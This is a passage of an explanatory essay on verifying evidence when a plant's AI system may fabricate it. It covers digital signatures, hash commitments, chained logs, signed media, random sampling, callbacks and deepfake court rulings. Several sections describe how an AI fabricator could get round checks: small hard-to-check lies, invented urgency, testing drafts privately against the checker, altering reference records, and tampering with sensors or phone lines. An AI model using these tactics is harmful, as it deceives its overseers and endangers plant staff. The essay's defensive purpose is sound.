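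Superhuman knowledge would only partly remove the limits set by materials and physical traces. A forger who knew enough would not buy notebooks with a modern binding, but he would still have to find old ones. A fabricator who produces only computer files avoids this problem, because a file has no paper to date. But nobody can prepare for every test invented later, as the men convicted on genetic evidence discovered. A superhuman chemist might foresee more of these tests than human checkers do, but whether it could foresee all of them is conjecture.

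On this division, the slips most likely to disappear are those a well-informed reader can find by studying the document alone. Checks against secrets, samples and records outside the fabricator's reach should remain useful for longer.

### Choosing lies that are hard to check

Kujau chose to write sixty volumes of diary, which gave checkers many places to find mistakes. A better planner could choose a smaller lie. Suppose the manager wants to hide corrosion. If he invents a whole inspection, checkers can look for the entry in the gate record, the invoice and the page in the inspector's diary that the visit should have left. If he instead changes the wall thickness on a genuine certificate from 17 millimetres to 21, everything else about the visit is real. With s at 0.1%, a lie with 100 checkable details survives a complete check 90% of the time, and one with five survives 99.5% of the time.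 The inspector's own copy would still expose either lie.

The fabricator can also mislead without making false statements. One of Yudkowsky's commenters recommends ambiguity. A person who ran up the stairs can say "I didn't walk up the stairs", and claim a misunderstanding if anyone finds out. *Deception after the erosion of secrecy* argues that if most people can look up the same facts, deception will depend less on secrets and lies, and more on which truths get attention, how they are framed and when they appear. This is a conjecture, but the experiment with true fragments about Charlie Hebdo suggests that language models can already mislead other models in this way.

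A more ambitious method is to change the records that people use for comparison. Hofmann did this with his prayer-book inscription, and the plant's AI system could alter old certificates to match a new forgery. A genuine certificate from the inspector would then look like the fake. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay said more generally that people with enough power can make anyone who tells the truth look like a liar. But each altered record needs to match any copies kept elsewhere, so although this method spoils some checks, it also gives checkers more places to look for a mismatch.

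Urgency works by reducing k. If a check takes five minutes, an officer with an hour to decide can make twelve, and a forgery with a 1% chance of failing each check passes 89% of the time. In a 40-hour working week she could make 480 checks, and the same forgery would pass less than 1% of the time. A forgery ten times better, with a 0.1% chance of failing each check, would pass 62% of the time over that week, so the fabricator gains more by inventing the one-hour deadline than by improving the forgery that much.

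### Practising against the checker

A fabricator who can observe the checker may not need to avoid slips. The forger with a 1% chance of failing each of 500 checks would pass them all with only about one draft in 150. But if he can run the same checks in private, he can discard the failures and submit the draft that passes. An AI system could produce 150 drafts of a certificate in a few minutes. This calculation assumes that the slips vary from draft to draft, and private testing does not help with a check that uses a secret or a record he cannot see.

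*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* suggests that the vault problem may be impossible to solve, even in principle, if the thief has access to the checking system. A thief who can run the system can see whether it would report a theft, and then do the opposite of what it predicts. The post recommends assuming that the thief lacks this access in the vault problem, but not making the same assumption in the wider problem of keeping advanced AI systems under control.

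Hidden checks can also become less reliable with use. Suppose developers keep some sensors secret, discover that their AI system has tampered with the visible ones, and redesign it until the two sets agree. They may have made the system honest, or selected a version that tampers with both. One commenter concluded that developers could rely on such a check only once. Another replied that its value would fall gradually, particularly if developers tried a quite different design after each failure instead of adjusting the old one. The first agreed that one use was not a strict limit, but worried that a team planning to repeat the test would fool itself.

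The same thing can happen without deliberate deception. If the officer rejects certificates for formatting errors and somebody trains the AI system on the ones she accepts, the system will learn to avoid those errors, whether or not the certificates are true.

### Checkers as capable as the fabricator

The target may have a capable AI system too. The system could make 500 checks while the officer was still reading the certificate, so human impatience would matter much less. It might also raise s, because a detail that looks arbitrary to the officer may contradict facts about steel that the system can draw on.

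Two pages connected with MIRI argue that capable systems are hard to deceive. They discuss whether developers could keep a useful AI system believing something false, but the reasoning also applies to a checker. MIRI's *Truth and Advantage* (2023) imagines people trying to convince a system that the Earth is flat. As the system learns more, it will eventually come across shadows of different lengths in two Egyptian cities and work out that the ground is curved, as Eratosthenes did. If its developers block that route, it will find another. *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that a tiny irregularity in Mercury's orbit helped Einstein show that Newton's theory was wrong. It claims only that keeping an AI deceived is unlikely to work for long with present methods, not that it is impossible.

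These arguments rest on examples, so applying them to future systems is conjecture. They are also stronger for some lies than for others. The shape of the Earth affects shadows, tides and voyages everywhere, and astronomers can observe Mercury again. But the pressure in one vessel on one Tuesday night can't be measured again, and it affected only a few things, most of them inside the plant. A system that could never be persuaded that the Earth was flat might therefore have no way to discover that two readings were false.

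Like the officer, the checker would depend on the information that reached it. According to Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, developers have extensive control over what AI systems see and believe, so the systems have difficulty knowing whether people are lying to them. *Being honest with AIs* makes the same point about developers' control over AI systems' memories. If the plant's AI system is the fabricator and the checker gets its files from that system, the checker has the same difficulty, however clever it is. It needs some readings, samples or records that the fabricator cannot alter, and its report must reach the officer by a route the fabricator does not control.

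It is unclear how much more capable the checker must be. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020) considers AI systems that have to judge whether other AI systems are sincere. It notes that researchers still cannot explain most of what the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* does, although it has only 302 neurons and the human brain is vastly larger. A checker might therefore have to rely on a system's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour, and hope that the system was not clever enough to hide them all. Even a system open to inspection could have changed something in its surroundings beforehand. Running a sufficiently powerful checker might also take more resources than the parties would gain from trusting one another.

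The post suggests that several parties could build the judge together, so that none of them could secretly bias it. The plant's owner, its insurer and a regulator might build a checker this way, since different mistakes would hurt each of them. Joint construction protects against a biased builder, but not against a fault that all the builders overlook.

The checker also has to report what it finds. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define honesty as accurately reporting one's beliefs, and point out that it may be hard to design an AI system that is honest about things hidden from the person asking. Most of what the officer would want to know is hidden from her. If engineers had trained the checker to give answers they approved of, it might become a human simulator, like the reporter in the vault example, and tell her only what an engineer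 would believe.

She might also ignore a correct warning. A commenter on *Trust maximizing AGI*, a post about designing AI systems to earn people's trust, wrote that people who discover a favourite leader has lied usually carry on as before. This is only one person's impression of politics, but the Special Operations Executive did much the same when it ignored the missing checks in Lauwers's messages.

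## Checks that do not rely on spotting the fake

Some checks work however good a forgery looks, because they test something the forger does not control. For example, a decision-maker can verify that a certificate was signed with the inspector's secret key, or telephone the inspector to confirm it. However, the forger can still attack the assumptions behind each check.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature uses two linked numbers called keys. The inspector keeps the *private key* secret and gives the *public key* to anyone who wants it. Signing and checking a certificate takes three steps:

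1. The inspector's software calculates a *hash* of the file, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
2. The software combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, which the inspector sends with the certificate.
3. The safety officer's software calculates the hash of the file she received, and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits it.

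If the digital signature matches the file, someone with the inspector's private key signed exactly that file. If a plant manager changed the recorded wall thickness from 17 millimetres to 21, the signature would no longer match, even if the page looked perfect. This protection is less certain than that of a random secret, because it relies on some calculations being too slow to carry out, which mathematicians believe but have not proved.

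The signature makes forgery less likely but does not make the inspector more accurate. If it lowers the probability the officer assigns to forgery from 10% to 0.1%, the certificate's likelihood ratio rises from about 6.3 to 17.7. The ratio cannot rise above 18, because the inspector still certifies some unsound vessels. If the manager bribed the inspector or adjusted his gauge, the false certificate would still carry a valid signature.

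A fabricator has several ways round a signature:

- He can steal the private key.
- He can give the officer his own public key and tell her it is the inspector's.
- He can make her screen show "signature valid" whatever the result.
- He can send her last year's certificate, which the inspector really did sign.
- He can withhold a signed refusal.

The officer can prevent most of these. She should get the public key from the inspector in person and check signatures on a device that the plant's AI system does not control. The inspector should put the date and the vessel's number in every certificate. He should also sign a verdict every month, pass or fail, so that she can treat a missing verdict as a fail. She can do little about a stolen key until the inspector notices the theft.

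### Commitments and chained logs

A *hash commitment* fixes a record before anyone reveals it. Suppose the officer wants to be sure nobody alters the month's staff reports after she starts asking about them. The shift leader puts all forty reports in one file, adds a long random number and gives her the hash of the combined data. When he later hands over the file and the number, she recalculates the hash and compares it with the one he gave her. If they match, the file has not changed since she received the first hash.

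The random number stops people from guessing the file's contents. Without it, if a file contained only the word "pass" or "fail", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched.

A commitment works only if the officer keeps the hash where the fabricator cannot replace it. It does not make the reports true or complete, and the shift leader can refuse to reveal the file. He could also give two people hashes of different files and later show each person the matching file, unless they compare hashes.

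A *chained log* applies the same idea to a growing record. Each entry in the pressure log includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes the 09:00 reading, its hash no longer matches the one in the 10:00 entry. But a fabricator who controls the whole log can quickly recalculate every later hash, so the altered chain will show no mismatch.

To prevent this, the logger has to send its latest hash to someone outside the plant. If the regulator receives a hash every hour and signs it with the time, the fabricator can rewrite only what the log has recorded since the last receipt. He would need the regulator's help to change older entries, such as yesterday's peak.

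A chained log does not stop an attacker from falsifying a reading before it is recorded. At Natanz, such a log would have preserved Stuxnet's 21-second loop of false sensor values and shown that nobody had changed them after they were recorded. An investigator could later have found the repetition in a record that nobody could clean up, but the operators would still have seen normal pressure during the attack.

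### Signed photographs and video

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which technology companies formed in 2021, applies signatures to pictures, video and sound. A camera or editing program attaches a *manifest*, publicly called Content Credentials, which is a signed statement of where a file came from and what someone has done to it. According to TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma*, a valid manifest does not prove that every statement in it is accurate, that nothing happened to the file before the first signature, or that the signer deserves trust.

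Companies adopted signed media more widely in 2026. C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined its steering committee. TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, but it used several methods, including watermarks and labels added by creators, so the figure is not a count of items with credentials. In September Apple announced that the iPhone 18 Pro could sign image data at capture. Gregory (2026), who has argued for such features with the human rights group WITNESS for more than a decade, welcomes this in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* Sony had offered signed photographs to news organisations since 2023, and planned to open a similar service, Camera Verify, to individual photographers on 2 December.

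A signature's value as evidence depends on when the video is signed. *Signing Right Away* (2025) explains that an ordinary program can certify only the pixels it receives, because it cannot tell whether they came from the camera's sensor. Someone can therefore feed it a fake video and get a valid signature, a result the paper calls "garbage in, gospel out". Signing inside the camera hardware prevents this, but someone can still point the camera at a screen playing a fake video. The sensor does record the light from the screen, so every statement in the manifest is true even though the video is fake.

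Prim.hu's *Vége az AI-val generált kamu képeknek?* reports that Sony's Camera Verify uses depth data from the moment of exposure to tell whether the camera photographed a solid scene or a flat surface such as a monitor. This makes it harder to pass off a photograph of a screen as a photograph of a real scene. It does not prevent someone from staging the scene, and Sony's service does not guarantee the truth of what a photograph shows. For example, the manager could take a signed photograph, with correct depth data, of a sound vessel at another plant.

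The standard also has technical gaps. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the standard promises to reveal tampering only with the credentials and certain parts of the file. The paper argues that any such system should detect changes to every part and ensure that the camera and the checker agree on the time. Otherwise the officer might receive a genuine photograph of the vessel with the wrong date.

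### When the credentials are missing

A fabricator can usually remove a manifest, so he does not have to defeat it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains that taking a screenshot discards the manifest, and that some social media sites discard it when users upload a file. People can also paste a copy of the credentials icon onto any picture, so viewers have to check the manifest itself.

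Missing credentials are weak evidence of forgery while most genuine photographs lack them. Suppose that 3% of genuine photographs reach the officer with credentials intact, and no fakes do. Missing credentials then have a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03, in favour of forgery. If 90% of genuine photographs kept their credentials, the ratio would be 10. Wider adoption would make missing credentials a useful warning, but it would also cast more suspicion on honest people with old phones.

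A *watermark*, a hidden pattern in the picture, can survive some of the changes that remove a manifest, and software can use it to find the original credentials. Attackers can also target this lookup. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites research in which attackers crafted files that matched someone else's genuine record. The watermark and the manifest can also disagree. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats a mismatch between a file and its signed history as a concrete reason to investigate, which a missing manifest does not provide.

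Some honest people will remove credentials on purpose. Masnick (2026) relays a WITNESS scenario in which a film-maker wants to send journalists footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. Her editing software asked for her name, email and country when she installed it, and its credentials might identify her. The operator who films the hissing valve has the same problem if the manager might dismiss him.

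### Random inspection

Someone who cannot check every record can check a random sample. Suppose the plant keeps a file of wall thicknesses at 1,000 numbered points on its vessel and pipes, and 20 of the figures are false. A technician measures 100 of the points again. To find the chance that he misses every false figure, imagine placing the 20 one at a time among the 900 points he will not visit:

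900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 881/981 ≈ 0.12

He therefore finds at least one with a probability of about 88%. This table gives the result for other samples and other numbers of false figures:

| Points measured again | 1 false figure | 5 false figures | 20 false figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 23% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 200 | 20% | 67% | 99% |

A technician can catch false wall measurements by measuring the metal again, however convincing the figures look. But he cannot remeasure last Tuesday's pressure, so a random check of the pressure log would require readings from a second recorder that the fabricator could not reach.

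The figures must also be final before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise, the manager could wait until the technician announced the sample and then correct only those figures. If he learns which 100 points the technician will visit before he submits his figures, he can put all 20 false figures elsewhere, and the chance of finding one is zero. If he learns only 90 of the 100 points and avoids them, the chance falls from 88% to about 20%.

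The officer can prevent this by copying the whole file, or taking its hash, before she draws any numbers. She should draw them herself, with dice or slips of paper. If she asks the plant's AI system for 100 random numbers, a fabricator who controls the system will choose the sample.

Random inspection works best against widespread falsification. If the manager only needs to hide two bad hours in a month of 720, a sample of 100 hours will include at least one of them only 26% of the time. But if he has to hide two bad hours every month, monthly samples have a 97% chance of including at least one within a year.

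A wrong figure does not prove fraud either. If a careless technician misrecorded 10 of the 1,000 points, a sample of 100 would find at least one mistake 65% of the time. The officer needs to check whether the errors all make the vessel seem safer, which would rarely happen through carelessness.

### Calling back and going to look

Calling back means asking a message's supposed sender about it, using contact details that did not come from the message. The Arup employee, for example, could have rung the finance chief on a number from the company directory. This check works even if the fake perfectly imitates the sender's stamp, face or writing, because the answer comes from the real person.

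Calling the inspector to check works only if the officer has the right number and the call reaches him. If the plant's telephones run through the AI system, dialling the correct number may connect her to a copy of his voice. She can use her own phone outside the plant, visit him, or agree with him in advance on a secret that the fabricator cannot guess. None of this helps if the inspector is lying or mistaken.

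If the equipment is inspected directly, the officer does not have to rely on the inspector's word either. She can read the gauge on the vessel, listen to the valve, or have a technician measure the wall from outside with ultrasound while the plant runs. She then depends on the instrument, the person using it and where they choose to measure, since an ultrasound reading at one spot will not detect corrosion half a metre away.

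### Deciding in stages

A decision-maker who cannot check the evidence in time can sometimes make a smaller decision first. This limits the harm from a false certificate, although it does not improve the evidence.

Suppose the certificate has arrived, the inspector is away for three days, and the officer ignores the certificate until she can reach him. She is 80% sure that the vessel is sound. A needless shutdown costs £100,000 a day. Running an unsound vessel at full pressure would cost £1 million on average over the three days, once she allows for the chance of a burst. Running at half pressure loses £40,000 a day in production and, she assumes, cuts the danger by nine-tenths. If she counts lost production only when the vessel is sound, since a corroded one has to stop anyway, the expected costs are:

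| Choice for three days | Needless loss of production | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | £240,000 | None | £240,000 |
| Full pressure | None | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Half pressure | £96,000 | £20,000 | £116,000 |

Half pressure is the cheapest choice here, though it is neither the safest nor the most productive. This depends on her assumption about how much it reduces the danger. If it reduced the danger by only a quarter, its total cost would be £246,000 and she should not choose it. She must also confirm at the vessel that the pressure has dropped, because the AI system could lower the figure on her screen without lowering the pressure.

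Committing in stages fails when the first step is already irreversible, as it was when the Special Operations Executive sent an agent to the Netherlands. It also fails if the target treats an uneventful first stage as proof that the source is honest, because a patient fabricator will behave well while the stakes are low. MI5's controlled agents did this by sending the Germans harmless truths.

### What the officer should check first

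The officer should nearly always begin by calling the inspector, because a call is so cheap. Suppose that running an unsound vessel for the month causes £10 million of harm on average, and that a needless shutdown for repairs costs £500,000. These figures fit her rule of running the plant only when she is more than 95% confident that the vessel is sound.

With a 10% allowance for forgery, she would run the plant on the certificate alone. In about 3.6% of the months in which she receives a certificate, she will learn from the call that the inspector refused to issue one. Stopping the plant saves about £6.9 million each time, so the call is worth roughly £250,000 on average.

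The call is worth even more to a more suspicious officer. With a 20% allowance, she would shut down the plant every month unless a call confirmed the certificate. Confirmation raises her confidence to 98.6%, enough for her to run the plant. The call saves about £330,000 on average, mostly by preventing needless shutdowns when the certificate is genuine.

If the inspector confirms the certificate, the vessel still has a 1.4% chance of being unsound, with an expected cost of about £137,000. Suppose an ultrasound survey costs £5,000, catches half of the unsound vessels and wrongly fails 2% of the sound ones. It would prevent about £68,000 of harm on average and cost about £15,000 in fees and needless shutdowns. She should therefore order the survey as well, but she should not open the vessel, because the £500,000 shutdown would cost far more than the remaining expected harm.

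The officer can go on using the AI system for part of each check:

| Check, in order | Assumed cost | What may pass through the AI system | What must stay outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the signature | Minutes | The signed certificate | The public key and the checking device |
| Call the inspector | Ten minutes | Nothing | The number and the call |
| Read the gauge and ask operators picked at random | One hour | A list of shifts, if she compares it with a paper copy | The choice of operators and their answers |
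| Measure the wall at random points | One day, £5,000 | The thickness file, once she has its hash | The random draw and the new measurements |
| Open the vessel | Several days, £500,000 | Nothing | The findings |

She checks the signature before ringing the inspector only because her device can do it in moments. A failed check is an urgent reason to ring, but when the stakes are this high she should ring even if the signature passes, in case someone has stolen the key. She can also save effort by arranging for the inspector to ring her after every inspection. She would then notice a missing call even in a month when she had no suspicion.

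### Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield

Courts face the same problem but have fewer ways to act in stages, since a judgment is hard to undo. In March 2025, the plaintiffs in a California housing dispute, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski to rule for them without a trial. Two of their video exhibits seemed to show a witness, Geri Haas, giving testimony. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes the judge's order at length.

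The judge compared the suspect videos with another exhibit, which she accepted as a real recording of Haas. The person in the suspect videos had a different accent and different gestures, spoke in a monotone, and moved her mouth out of time with the words. The plaintiffs tried to blame Haas for the video. The file's metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus, a model too old to run Apple's AI features, and the judge rejected their explanation.

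The judge found these fakes by their flaws, which better software would remove. A stronger check is to insist on questioning the witness in person, which is in effect calling back. Even a perfect video does not help a party who cannot produce the witness. According to EDRM, an organisation for lawyers who handle electronic evidence, one of the plaintiffs mentioned at a hearing in June that some witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or that she could not contact them.

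Kolakowski suspected further exhibits, but wrote that she did "not have the time, funding, or technical expertise" to establish whether they were authentic. She did not have to settle that question to dismiss the plaintiffs' case in September 2025, because they had deliberately submitted other false evidence. She decided against referring them for prosecution. TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* reports that she refused to reconsider in November. A penalty this severe for one proven fake discourages others, which matters in any test that people can cheat.

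### The proposed federal rules

The US federal courts have considered two changes to their rules of evidence. Neither was in force in November 2026.

Proposed Rule 707 concerns evidence that a party admits came from an AI system, such as a forecast by the plant's AI system that the vessel was sound. If the party offers it without an expert witness, the court would test its reliability as it would an expert's opinion. The judges' advisory committee published the proposal for comment in August 2025. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes objections that the rule could burden routine evidence such as surveillance footage and location data, and that poorer parties could not afford the experts.

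The committee then narrowed the rule from "machine-generated" evidence to AI. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the new draft, which would ordinarily require an expert but allow other proof in exceptional circumstances. An accompanying note suggests that courts consider which records a system keeps, which it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce its output. These questions would help expose filtering as well as error.

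Proposed Rule 901(c) concerns deepfakes, which the other rule does not cover because the party offering one denies that AI made it. At present, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that a recording is genuine, and one witness who knows the facts can usually supply it. Under the draft, if the opponent produced enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated the item, the party offering it would have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. A witness vouching for it would usually not be enough at that point, since the witness might have been fooled too.

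The first step protects genuine recordings from casual accusations, but it also protects the best fakes. If a forged video contains no mistakes, the opponent must find evidence outside it, such as proof that the person shown was elsewhere. Someone who was alone at the time may have no such evidence.

In May 2026 the committee postponed both proposals and decided to keep the deepfake rule ready in case courts need it. Furman reports that few courts have had to deal with the problem. Only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had encountered a deepfake challenge, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). The survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged, so it is better evidence of the demand for a rule than of the number of forgeries.

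When the committee heard from technical experts on 15 October, representatives of OpenAI and Meta said that courts would find it increasingly hard to establish whether recordings were authentic (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake*, 2026). Baker Botts thought the committee seemed split. By 3 November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

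### The cost of rejecting genuine evidence

A stricter authentication rule can exclude more genuine evidence than fake evidence. Suppose parties offer a court 1,000 recordings, of which 10 are fake. If the court requires proof of authenticity for every recording, and honest parties cannot supply it for 5% of the genuine ones, the court will exclude about 50 genuine recordings and at most 10 fakes.

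Now suppose the court demands proof only after an opponent gives a reason for doubt, and that opponents can give one for six of the fakes and 20 of the genuine recordings. At the same 5% rate, the court will lose about one genuine recording and may exclude the six fakes. The other four fakes will get through. Whether this is better depends on how much harm a fake does compared with the loss of a genuine recording, which in a criminal trial might be the one that clears the defendant.

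Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, summarises similar guidance for Canadian judges, who should neither accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists nor brush it aside. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated, an approach that limits the liar's dividend.

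Ontario's rule-makers consulted on a different test for civil cases. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes a procedure under which a court would exclude challenged AI evidence unless the party offering it showed that its value as proof outweighed its prejudicial effect. A judge using this test could exclude a doubtful, inflammatory video but admit a doubtful photograph of a serial number, because the photograph would do less harm if fake.

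The officer can often avoid choosing between accepting and rejecting the evidence. If an operator sends her an unsigned video of a hissing valve, she can walk to the valve with him and listen, without having to decide whether the video is authentic.
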